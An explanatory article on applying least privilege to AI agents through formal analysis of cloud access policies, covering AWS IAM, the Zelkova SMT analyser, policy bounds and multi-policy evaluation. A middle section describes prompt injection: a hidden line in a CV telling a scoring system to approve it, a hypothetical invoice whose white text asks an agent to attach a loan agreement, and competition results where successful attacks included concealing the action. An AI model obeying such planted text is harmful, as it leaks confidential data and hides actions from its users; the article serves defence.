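# Least privilege for AI agents through formal analysis of access policies

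## AI agents, access policies and least privilege

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should have only the permissions needed for the job. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, such as a file reader or a mail client, in a loop. Agents work on real accounts and files, so somebody has to decide which ones they may access. That decision is usually written as an access policy, a set of rules that allow some requests and deny others. Formal analysis of access policies means translating the rules into logic and using a program to prove what they permit. Such a proof covers every possible request, including those that nobody thought to test.

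### From a task to a request

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loop with a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model might call a search tool, look at the results, call another tool to fetch the relevant messages, and then call one that writes to the disk, a sequence that nobody specified in advance. Many tools are now available to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling tools on servers.

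The file store or mail server behind an agent's tool has its own access control, which engineers designed for people and ordinary software, and it accepts requests only from identities it recognises. The tool therefore presents a credential, a key, token or session that lets its holder make requests under a particular identity. That identity may be the user's or the agent's own. In both cases, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), the credential's permissions are typically fixed when it is issued, and the part of the agent that plans the work cannot see them.

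The identity an agent gets depends largely on where it runs. In April 2026 guidance, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, described two common arrangements. A coding assistant on a developer's machine uses whatever credentials the developer configured, which often carry the developer's own administrator rights. An agent on a cloud hosting service runs under an identity whose permissions apply to everything the agent does, unless its developers write extra code to narrow them for a particular tool call.

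An agent that handles a company's invoices serves as a running example. Each morning it checks new invoices for errors and emails suppliers about any it finds. It has a tool that reads files from the company's cloud storage and a tool for email. Its cloud identity is allowed to read everything under `finance/` except `finance/payroll/`, but its owner wants it to read only files under `finance/invoices/`.

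### How an access policy decides

A cloud provider defines identities and evaluates policies in its identity and access management (IAM) system. Whenever the file tool fetches a document, the storage service receives a request. AWS's *How IAM works* lists what a request contains. The *principal* is the identity under which the request is made. The *action* is the operation, such as reading or deleting, and the *resource* is the thing to be read or deleted. The *context* includes the network address, the time and similar facts.

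The invoice agent's principal is a role. A role has permissions, as a user account does, but it belongs to no single person. AWS's *IAM roles* describes it as an identity for anyone who needs it to assume, subject to a list of who may do so, and whoever assumes it receives temporary credentials instead of a lasting password. In simplified notation, the policy on the invoice agent's role has two rules:

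```
allow   invoice-agent   read   finance/*
deny    invoice-agent   read   finance/payroll/*
```

The star stands for any sequence of characters. A request fails if no rule matches it, which is called *default denial*. A matching allow rule permits the request unless a deny rule also matches, regardless of the order of the rules.

| File requested | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `finance/invoices/1042.pdf` | allow | succeeds |
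| `finance/payroll/march.csv` | allow and deny | fails |
| `legal/lease.pdf` | none | fails |
| `finance/contracts/bank-loan.pdf` | allow | succeeds |

The invoice agent's role grants access to `finance/` and excludes `payroll`. Whoever wrote the policy thought of payroll but not contracts, so the agent also has access to the bank loan. Any new folder that a colleague creates beside `payroll` is open to the agent from the start. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper whose design principles security courses still teach, gives a reason to prefer rules that grant access over rules that exclude it. A mistake in a granting rule tends to deny someone access, and that person soon complains, while a mistake in an excluding rule tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

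### Three readings of least privilege

The same 1975 paper contains the classic statement of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

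Under least privilege, the permissions a program should have depend largely on what counts as its job. This is usually clear for a program that does one fixed thing, but an agent's job can be defined in at least three ways, which lead to different permissions.

*Least for the job* covers all the work the owner deploys the agent to do. The invoice agent needs only to read all invoices and send mail. *Least for the task* covers only the current instruction. If the instruction is to check one supplier's March invoices, the agent needs to read only a few files. *Least for the step* covers only the next tool call. While the agent is sending its message to the supplier, it needs no access to files.

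Recent work on agents leans towards the narrower readings. Christodorescu and colleagues use the task reading. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it access to nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody can write this policy until the user gives the instruction. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply least privilege to each step, so an agent that gains extra rights for one action should lose them as soon as the action is complete.

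A single fixed set of permissions can be exactly right for the job and still fail for the task and the step. Write *T₁*, *T₂* and so on for the permissions that each task needs. The job needs all of them together:

*J = T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ*

Any role that lets the agent do all its work must contain *J*, so the smallest such role is *J* itself. But if any two tasks need different permissions, *J* gives the agent permissions it does not need during at least one of them. The same argument applies to the steps within a task. Drafting the role more carefully does not remove the excess, because it comes from keeping the role fixed while the work changes.

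Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository. The user could issue a narrower token for this task, but the next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the narrower token doesn't allow that.

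Under the tighter readings of least privilege, a person or program has to work out what each task needs and change the permissions as the work proceeds. If the user is asked to approve every change, they may stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The invoice agent's owner wants it to have access to invoices and nothing else in the file store, which is least privilege in the job reading. This is the least demanding of the three readings, and a standing policy can meet it, though the agent's present role does not.

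### Why agents strain the principle

Least privilege is easier to apply to phone apps than to agents. An Android app mostly does a fixed set of things. Its developer chooses permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and a reviewer can check the code to confirm that the app needs each one. As Christodorescu and colleagues observe, an agent has no comparable app to review. It works from a plain-language request that can change from one minute to the next. When the GitLab user then asks the agent to summarise issue 745, its permissions should change too. Wiping the agent's memory and working out a new policy is safe, but loses what the agent has learned. Keeping the memory means adjusting permissions while it still contains text from strangers.

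Agents are also hard to predict because they choose their actions at run time. AWS points out that reading an agent's code shows which tools it has, but not which ones it will call or with what arguments. It advises assuming that the agent could use any permission it holds. An administrator with the right to delete every file in a store normally knows which files matter. Even without an attacker, an agent with the same right might mistake production data for temporary files and delete it, and it can make thousands of calls in a few seconds.

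An attacker can also steer an agent through the text it reads. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. David C traces the weakness to how language models work. Programmers know how to stop SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

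Telling agents to ignore every instruction they come across would severely limit what they can do. An agent has to follow the instructions in a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly decide to read both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

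*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call they were trying to trigger, so these rates are higher than would be expected under ordinary conditions. Newer models resist attacks better. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test,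 its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

These large improvements lower the risk for the invoice agent but do not remove it, because anyone can send a company an invoice, and can send another if the first one fails. Suppose a supplier's PDF contains a line in white type asking for the latest loan agreement to be attached to the reply. If the agent complies, the file store will return the agreement, because the request comes from a valid principal that is allowed to read it. The argument for putting the limit in a policy outside the model is that, if the role had no permission for `finance/contracts/`, the request would fail whatever the model had read and however badly it had reasoned.

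### What the owner would have to prove

Watching the invoice agent for a month would not tell its owner that it can read only invoices. An agent that has never opened the loan agreement may open it tomorrow. The owner needs a statement about all possible requests, and the role's policy, unlike the model, is a short text with an exact meaning. Let *r* be the name of a file that the agent asks to read. One line can then express what the policy allows, and another what the owner wants to rule out:

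```
r starts with "finance/"  and  r does not start with "finance/payroll/"
r does not start with "finance/invoices/"
```

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any strings, numbers or bit vectors make a logical formula true and, if so, gives an example. Here the owner would ask it for an *r* that satisfies both lines. It would return a counterexample, such as `finance/contracts/bank-loan.pdf`, which shows that the role is too wide. If the owner changes the allow rule to `finance/invoices/*`, the solver proves that no such *r* remains.

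The technique predates the current wave of AI agents. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that turns cloud policies into formulas of this kind, and reports that it was already running many millions of times a day. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2019) contrasts the method with heuristics and pattern matching, which cannot support claims about all requests.

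The owner's proof about the corrected role covers only one policy, and extending it to the agent requires further premises. The policy must stay unchanged, no other policy may give the role more access, and the agent must be unable to take on a different role or edit the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder raised this problem with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on.

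A proof that the invoice agent's role cannot read payroll keeps the agent out of payroll only if every read goes through that role. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object. If the agent could also run shell commands on a machine where a developer had left administrator keys, it could use those keys to read payroll even though the proof still held. The mail tool needs the same scrutiny because it has its own credential. If that credential can search a mailbox as well as send from it, the agent can read a payroll file that someone attached to a message last year, regardless of the file store's policy.

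Even if all these premises hold, the agent can still mail a stranger an invoice it is allowed to read, because the owner's wish concerns only reading. To rule this out, the owner would have to state and prove a second property, about what the agent may send and to whom.

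## How a solver compares two access policies

Two handwritten lines of logic were enough to check the invoice agent's role, but real policies often have many rules with conditions, and writing the logic by hand would soon lead to mistakes. Zelkova, the AWS analyser, translates policies into logic automatically. Its users write the limit as a second access policy in the same language as the first, and Zelkova compares the two.

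### From a policy to a formula

Zelkova turns a policy into a formula about one unknown request. The variables *p*, *a* and *r* stand for the request's principal, action and resource, and further variables stand for facts in its context. The formula is true for the requests that the policy allows and false for all others. Backes and colleagues build it in three layers, in which ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

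```
policy     =  (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)
rule       =  (p = v₁ ∨ p = v₂ ∨ …) ∧ (a = w₁ ∨ …) ∧ (r = x₁ ∨ …) ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ …
condition  =  k exists ∧ (op(k, y₁) ∨ op(k, y₂) ∨ …)
```

In the first line, *A₁*, *A₂* and so on are the allow rules, and *D₁*, *D₂* and so on are the deny rules. AWS calls a rule a "statement". Default denial needs no extra clause, because a request that matches no allow rule makes the first bracket false. The order of the rules has no effect, because "A or B" means the same as "B or A".

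The second line describes a single rule. A rule may list several principals, actions and resources, and a request needs to match only one of each. It must meet every condition, however. The third line describes a condition on a context key *k*, such as the source address. The request must contain the key, and the key's value must pass the comparison *op* (equality, for example) with at least one of the listed values.

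The two rules on the invoice agent's role become:

```
R  =   (p = "invoice-agent" ∧ a = "read" ∧ r matches "finance/*")
     ∧ ¬(p = "invoice-agent" ∧ a = "read" ∧ r matches "finance/payroll/*")
```

The policy language has no loops, so the formula can cover every request. Backes and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of policies in XACML, another policy language. That analysis limited the size of its search and could therefore miss a violation beyond the limit.

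### Wildcards, addresses and missing facts

A wildcard pattern such as `finance/*` must be translated into more basic terms for a solver. For most patterns with one or two stars, Zelkova uses tests for how a string begins, how it ends and what it contains. For example, `finance/*` becomes "*r* begins with `finance/`". The pattern `cs2*/*Exam` becomes three tests: the string begins with `cs2`, contains `/` and ends with `Exam`.

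Such tests can accept strings that the pattern doesn't match. The string `abc` begins with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc`, because the two parts would have to share the letter *b*. Zelkova adds a clause that excludes `abc`. The tests for `a*b*c*d` have a problem that is harder to fix, because they don't require the *b* to come before the *c*. Zelkova translates patterns with more than two stars, or with a question mark (which stands for exactly one character), into regular expressions, which are a standard notation for sets of strings but are harder for solvers to handle.

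The formula represents each network address as a row of bits. An IPv4 address such as 11.22.33.7 has 32 bits, and policies usually name a block of addresses. The block `11.22.33.0/24` contains every address whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33. To test whether an address belongs to it, the formula sets the last eight bits to zero and compares the result with 11.22.33.0. For the larger block `11.22.0.0/16`, it sets the last sixteen bits to zero and compares the result with 11.22.0.0. A solver can then prove that every address in the smaller block is also in the larger one, without checking them one by one.

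A request may also lack a fact that a condition refers to. Suppose a rule applies only to requests from one virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS, and a request arrives with no VPC recorded. AWS has two versions of the equality condition, which differ only in this case:

| Condition | Formula | VPC matches | VPC differs | VPC missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | vpc exists ∧ vpc = "vpc-1" | true | false | false |
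| `StringEqualsIfExists` | vpc exists ⇒ vpc = "vpc-1" | true | false | true |

The arrow means "implies". An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a missing VPC makes the second formula true. An allow rule with the second condition therefore also admits requests that have no VPC.

### Faults that a pattern check misses

Some AWS customers check their policies with scripts that look for suspicious patterns, such as a star in place of the principal. Backes and colleagues show how a missing fact can defeat such a script, using two policies for a message queue. Both let any principal send messages, apparently on condition that the messages come from a source called `mytopic`:

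```
allow  *  sendMessage  *   if  ArnEquals               source = mytopic
allow  *  sendMessage  *   if  ForAllValues:ArnEquals  source = mytopic
```

`ArnEquals` compares the names that AWS gives to resources. With the prefix `ForAllValues`, the condition checks every source value in the request, and it also holds if there are none. Anybody can therefore write to the second queue by sending a message with no source. A script that looks for a star without a condition would pass both policies. Zelkova's formula for the first policy requires the source to exist, while its formula for the second is an implication like the one in the table. Zelkova therefore correctly marks only the second queue as open to the world.

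A programmer could add `ForAllValues` to the script's list of suspicious patterns, but the script would still raise false alarms. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* gives an example in which one rule lets everyone upload to a storage bucket and another denies every principal except account 123456789012. The script flags the policy because the first rule contains a wildcard (`*`), even though nobody outside the account has access. In the formula, the deny rule adds the constraint *p* = 123456789012. An outsider's request would also need *p* ≠ 123456789012, and no value satisfies both. To avoid this false alarm, the script would have to work out how the rules interact, which is what a policy analyser does.

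### Comparing two policies

Policy *X* is at most as permissive as policy *Y* if *Y* allows every request that *X* allows. In logic, this means that the formula *X ⇒ Y* is valid, or true for every possible request. The implication fails only for a request that *X* allows and *Y* does not, so Zelkova has a solver search for one:

```
X ∧ ¬Y
```

Any values that make this formula true describe a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, *X* is at most as permissive as *Y*. It proves this by showing that the constraints contradict one another, as the two constraints on the outsider's account number do, so it doesn't have to try each request.

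Running the check in both directions shows whether *X* is less permissive than *Y*, more permissive, or equivalent, or whether the two are incomparable because each allows something the other does not.

Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university course. Policy *X* lets students read `Exam.pdf` and lets teaching assistants read both `Exam.pdf` and `Answer.pdf`. Policy *Y* lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. The solver proves *X ⇒ Y*, meaning that *Y* allows everything *X* allows. The converse is false. One counterexample is a student who reads `ClassRoster.pdf`, and another is a stranger who reads the answers, since *Y* bars only students from reading them. The proof of *X ⇒ Y* is correct but is little reassurance to the university, because *Y* lets anyone on the internet read files in the folder.

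### The invoice agent between two bounds

The invoice agent's owner can write the limit as a policy with one rule, which serves as the upper bound:

```
U:   allow   invoice-agent   read   finance/invoices/*
```

To compare the role with this bound, the solver looks for a request that satisfies *R ∧ ¬U*. Written out, that is:

```
   p = "invoice-agent" ∧ a = "read" ∧ r begins with "finance/"
∧ ¬(p = "invoice-agent" ∧ a = "read" ∧ r begins with "finance/payroll/")
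∧ ¬(p = "invoice-agent" ∧ a = "read" ∧ r begins with "finance/invoices/")
```

The first line fixes the principal and the action. With those fixed, the second line holds only if *r* does not begin with `finance/payroll/`, and the third only if *r* does not begin with `finance/invoices/`. The only unknown left is the string *r*, and `finance/contracts/a.pdf` satisfies all three lines. So does `finance/q`, and the solver may return either one because nothing in the formula requires the file to exist. The counterexample shows that the role would permit the read, even if there is currently no file at that path.

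The owner could add a deny rule for contracts, but the check would then fail on another file, such as `finance/tax/2025.pdf`, and would keep failing as long as the policy allowed any folder other than `invoices`. If the owner instead narrows the allow rule to `finance/invoices/*`, the formula requires *r* both to begin with `finance/invoices/` and not to begin with it. No request can satisfy both conditions, so none can exceed the bound.

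A policy that allows nothing passes every upper-bound check, so the owner also needs a lower bound *L*, a policy containing the requests that the role must always allow. The solver looks for a request that *L* allows and the role does not. The agent has to read all invoices, so *L* is the same single rule as *U*. If a colleague tightens the role to `finance/invoices/2026/*`, the new role passes the upper-bound check, but the lower-bound check returns a file the agent can no longer open, such as `finance/invoices/2025/0931.pdf`. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, uses Zelkova to run this kind of check when a customer signs up, confirming that the customer's policy gives the service the permissions it needs.

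An upper bound also rules out everything it does not mention. If the role later gains permission to write to a log, the check against *U* fails, even though the owner was only worried about reading. To limit only one action, the bound has to allow all the others explicitly. Backes and colleagues do this for a university that wants its files read only from its own VPC. The first rule of their bound allows reads from that VPC, and the second allows every other action from anywhere. Any counterexample must then be a read from outside the VPC.

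In 2023 AWS added two comparisons to IAM Access Analyzer, its service for reviewing policies, so that customers don't have to construct such bounds themselves. `CheckNoNewAccess` uses the old version of a policy as the upper bound for the new one. `CheckAccessNotGranted` takes a list of permissions that a policy must not grant. In an example from Amazon Science, a developer restricts a bucket policy from everyone to one account but also adds permission to delete the bucket. `CheckNoNewAccess` fails because the old version did not grant that permission, and a security engineer can then look at the change. When a check fails, the service reports which rule is responsible. In 2018 Zelkova returned only a verdict, and its users had to find the fault themselves.

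All these comparisons concern single requests. An agent that reads an invoice and then mails it to a stranger makes two requests, and each may stay within its bound. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026), which covers policies for connected devices, found no earlier work that verifies where information can flow under such policies.

### Speed, timeouts and trust in the answer

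Comparing policies that contain wildcards is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, but the policies people write are rarely close to it. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of one million policy questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read and translate the policies.

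The remaining cases are hard to predict, because a small change in how Zelkova encodes a question can make a quick search run forever. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. In 2018 it used Z3, CVC4 and Z3Automata, AWS's own extension of Z3 for regular expressions. Backes and colleagues compared them on two million questions, half of which had a satisfying request. Z3 was fastest on about 96% and CVC4 on nearly all the rest. Z3Automata was fastest on only 525, but often on questions that the other two would never have finished.

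If no solver finishes in time, or if a policy uses a feature that Zelkova doesn't support, the answer is "unknown", which a cautious system has to treat as a failure. For example, S3 Block Public Access is an AWS feature that uses Zelkova to stop customers from accidentally opening their storage to the internet. If its check on a bucket times out, it treats the bucket as public and may lock out people who are entitled to use it, even though nobody has changed the policy. AWS faced this risk when it planned to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. In tests, cvc5 answered some questions that CVC4 could not but timed out on others that CVC4 could answer, so AWS kept both. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) lists the current solvers as Z3, CVC4, cvc5 and NFA2SAT.

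Usage has grown since 2018, when Zelkova ran many millions of times a day. By 2022 it was generating a billion solver queries a day. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, from 2026, reports billions of queries a day across all the services of Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* attributes about one billion a day to cvc5 alone, across several products that include IAM Access Analyzer. These figures do not give a growth rate for Zelkova because they count different things, and one policy question can set off several solver runs.

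Anyone can check a counterexample by applying the policy's rules to that one request. A result that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Users have to trust the solver unless it also produces a proof that a second program can verify.

They also have to trust that the formula agrees with the software that decides real requests. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how AWS spent four years rebuilding that software in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The new engine behaves as its predecessor did, has run since 2024, and handles about a billion requests a second. Zelkova's formulas are a separate description of the same rules. Barnett and colleagues, who extended the analysis to several policies at once, trust the single-policy formulas because of heavy testing and more than seven years of use, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

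### When nobody has written a bound

Many people who write policies never write an upper bound for them. Block Public Access supplies one for them, "not public", which AWS had to define. A policy that admits only named accounts is plainly not public, but one that admits anyone connecting from certain network addresses is harder to classify. A single company may own millions of addresses, yet a few hundred blocks of that size would cover the whole internet.

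In *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at 2²⁴ addresses (about 16.8 million), which they give as the largest block that any one organisation owns. Solvers are poor at counting solutions, so their method first sorts the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike. The formula then tests one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups that the policy allows. In an evaluation on 700,000 policies, the method took less than three seconds for 99.999% of them.

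IAM Access Analyzer can also work without any bound. It produces a short list of who has access, and a person decides whether each entry is acceptable. The method behind it is stratified abstraction, which Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain with a policy that has three rules. The first allows requests from Network A or Network B. The second allows requests from Organisation 2. The third denies requests from Network B unless they come from Organisation 1. It is not obvious who ends up with access:

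| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Network B** | allowed | denied | denied |
| **Any other network** | denied | allowed | denied |

Listing every allowed cell would be accurate but long, and real policies depend on many more than two facts. Stratified abstraction uses broader descriptions. It starts with "any network, any organisation" and uses Zelkova to test whether the policy allows a request that no narrower description covers. Such a request would come from a network and an organisation that the policy doesn't name, and the policy denies it. The description is too broad, so the method splits it into four: Network A with any organisation, Network B with any organisation, Organisation 1 from any network, and Organisation 2 from any network.

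For Network A, the test is a request from an unnamed organisation on that network. The policy allows it, so "Network A" goes on the list and needs no further splitting. "Organisation 2" goes on the list for the same reason. Network B and Organisation 1 both fail the test. The only combination beneath them that the list does not already cover is Network B together with Organisation 1, which the policy allows. After six solver queries instead of nine, the list is complete:

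- anyone on Network A
- Organisation 2
- Organisation 1 on Network B

Backes and colleagues prove that such a list always covers every request the policy allows, though it may cover some others as well. For example, the entry "Organisation 2" includes Organisation 2 on Network B, which the policy denies. An exact entry would need an "except" clause, and the designers preferred plain positive statements. The inaccuracy is on the safe side, because a reviewer who accepts every entry has not overlooked any access.

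The test on difficult cases used the 165 policies, out of 1,387 in actual use, that had at least ten possible findings (a finding is one entry on the list). Their median length was 91 lines. For 64% of them, the list contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. The average time per finding was less than 430 milliseconds for every policy except one, where it was about 2.3 seconds.

This list would have helped the invoice agent's owner less. IAM Access Analyzer, as AWS first designed it, reports who outside an account can reach the account's resources. The invoice agent belongs to the company's own account, so the list would not show its access to the bank loan.

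### Whether policies need proofs

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for problems of this kind. The speaker had built a simplified version of Zelkova from its published description.

AWS's own figures give some support to the view that people can review many policies without a solver. Of the 1,387 policies that Backes and colleagues sampled for stratified abstraction, 88% had fewer than ten possible findings, few enough for a person to go through. AWS's solver for difficult patterns was the fastest on only 525 of two million questions. The invoice agent's role has just two rules, and anyone who reads them with contracts in mind will see the gap.

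Even a short policy can be hard to read correctly. The open message queue has one rule with one condition, and its fault is in how it handles a missing fact. Someone would also have to decide which policies are simple enough to check by eye. It is easier to run the solver on all of them, since each question takes a fraction of a second. Even if faulty policies are rare, an attacker who can steer an agent needs only one.

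Stedi, a company that stores and processes business data for its customers on AWS, built its own analyser to show that no Stedi employee could ever reach customer data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the analyser, which is built on the Z3 solver and compares each role with a list of sensitive permissions. The result is "allowed" if the role has all of them, "prohibited" if it has none, and "inconclusive" if it has some but not all.

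In one run, the team looked for roles outside the customer's control that could read and write stored files. They found the three "allowed" roles they expected, plus an unexpected "inconclusive" role that could read any file but write none. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a case with too little evidence for a decision. That seems too weak, because the solver had shown that the role could read the files, and for a company that promises confidentiality, reading is itself a breach. A single check for whether the role had *any* of the listed permissions would have given a clear answer.

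A text search for `Get*`, the permission in question, would probably have found this role too, so the discovery alone is weak evidence for using a solver. The results for the other roles are better evidence, because the analyser proved that they had none of the listed permissions, which an empty search would not have shown. The proofs have gaps, since the analyser ignores conditions and any policies attached to the files themselves. The analyser is also slower than Zelkova on hard cases. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds, and the team had seen others take a minute or more. Extra wildcards made the times less predictable.

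The speaker also made a second criticism, which faster solvers do not address. In the talk's abstract, the speaker warned that "your verification is only as strong as your specification", and added that broad specifications are difficult to write as comparisons between policies. The university's VPC bound, for example, has to allow every action it is not about. The speaker still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools. The invoice agent's bound was easy to write, but it limits the agent to a folder, while the owner is concerned about what the files contain. If a colleague saves a scan of the loan agreement under `finance/invoices/`, the agent can read it, and both checks still pass.

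## What an agent can reach when policies and roles combine

The owner's proof about the invoice agent's corrected role covers only one of the policies that affect what the agent can reach. An agent's "permissions" can mean any of three things:

- *What one policy allows* is the set of requests that make that policy's formula true. Zelkova compares this set with a bound.
- *Effective permissions* are the requests that succeed once the cloud provider has applied every relevant policy.
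- *Reachable authority* is everything the agent could come to do through a series of permitted moves, such as taking on another role, starting a program that runs under one, or rewriting a policy.

Effective permissions may be narrower than the role's policy, because an organisation-wide policy forbids something the role allows, or wider, because the file store's own policy grants more access. Reachable authority always includes the effective permissions and can go far beyond them.

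### The policies behind one decision

AWS has several types of policy, and more than one may apply to a request. The main ones are:

| Type | Belongs to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | a user, group or role | grants permissions to that identity |
| Resource-based policy | a resource, such as a storage bucket | grants named principals access to that resource |
| Permissions boundary | a user or role | limits what identity-based policies can grant, but grants nothing itself |
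| Service control policy | an account or group of accounts in an organisation | limits what principals in those accounts can do, but grants nothing itself |

The policy on the invoice agent's role is identity-based. A matching deny rule in any of these policies makes a request fail. Without one, the result depends on which policies allow the request and on whether the principal and the resource belong to the same AWS account. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, condense AWS's 2022 documentation into a formula that comes down to two cases:

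```
same account:        organisation ∧ (resource ∨ (identity ∧ boundary))
different accounts:  organisation ∧ resource ∧ identity ∧ boundary
```

Each term is true when a policy of that type allows the request. The term for a boundary or organisation-wide policy also counts as true if the account has no such policy.

The invoice agent's role and the file store are in the same account, so a grant in either one's policy is enough. Suppose a colleague adds a rule to the file store's policy that lets several roles, including `invoice-agent`, read `finance/contracts/*`. The agent can now read the bank loan, although nobody has changed its role and both of the owner's checks on that role still pass.

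A deny rule that has no effect within its own policy can still matter when policies combine. Once the owner has narrowed the role's allow rule to `finance/invoices/*`, Zelkova would prove the role's policy equivalent with or without the old rule that denies payroll. But if the file store's policy ever allowed the agent to read payroll, only that deny rule would block the request. An analysis of several policies therefore has to distinguish denying a request from merely not allowing it.

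### Access across accounts

Barnett and colleagues show that an analyser cannot rely on querying Zelkova about each policy separately and joining the answers with "and" and "or", as in the formula above. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read from a storage bucket called Photo in account 222.

In case A, the bucket's policy grants access to account 111, but Ace has no policy of its own. AWS refuses the request because nobody in account 111 has given Ace that access. In case B, Ace's policy allows the read, but the bucket has no policy. AWS refuses again because account 222 has not granted access to anyone outside it. In case C, Ace's policy allows the read and the bucket's policy grants access to account 111. AWS allows this request, even though the bucket's policy doesn't mention Ace.

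| Case | Ace's policy allows Ace | Bucket's policy allows Ace | Bucket's policy allows account 111 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | fails |
| B | yes | no | no | fails |
| C | yes | no | yes | succeeds |

In both case B and case C, Zelkova's answers about Ace are yes for the role's policy and no for the bucket's. The results differ, so no rule that combines only those two answers can be right in both cases. The fourth column contains the missing fact. By granting access to an account, the bucket's owner lets that account's administrators choose which of their roles may use it. The owner doesn't need to know what roles the account has.

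IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, the tool that Barnett and colleagues built, handles delegation by evaluating the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the whole account:

```
  Ace's policy allows 111/Ace
∧ ( bucket's policy allows 111/Ace
    ∨ ( the principal is a role or user  ∧  bucket's policy allows 111 ) )
```

Zelkova supplies the formula for each line about a policy. The formulas use the same variables for the action and the resource, so the solver must find a single request that satisfies all of them. A principal can delegate only access that it has. The full model also covers longer chains of delegation, such as from an account to a role and then to a temporary session of that role.

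### Testing the model against the engine

Barnett and colleagues designed a small language for the model, in which each line corresponds to a line of the engine, the software that decides real requests. They had considered translating the engine directly, but its programmers had written it for speed, and the resulting formulas would have been hard for solvers and people to work with. AWS's documentation was also unsuitable because it was too general to match against the code.

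They then generated about 1,500 test cases. Each case combined several types of policy and specified whether each policy allowed the request, denied it, or did neither. They ran every case through the model, the engine, and a third program they had written from AWS's documentation. The model and the engine agreed on every case, which is good evidence that the model combines policies the way the engine does. For each individual policy, the model relies on Zelkova.

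The program based on the documentation missed two edge cases. One involved combining a permissions boundary with `NotPrincipal`, which applies a rule to everyone except the principals it lists. Even an administrator who followed the documentation carefully could have predicted the wrong result. AWS has since changed the documentation to warn customers not to use a `NotPrincipal` deny rule for users or roles that have a boundary.

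The extra policies add little time. On a random sample of one million requests, the median answer took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349. An Amazon security team had previously used its own rules to combine policies for Zelkova. On 3,819 of that team's requests, the new tool gave the same answers and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The team still switched to the new tool because its model had been tested against the engine and covered more types of policy.

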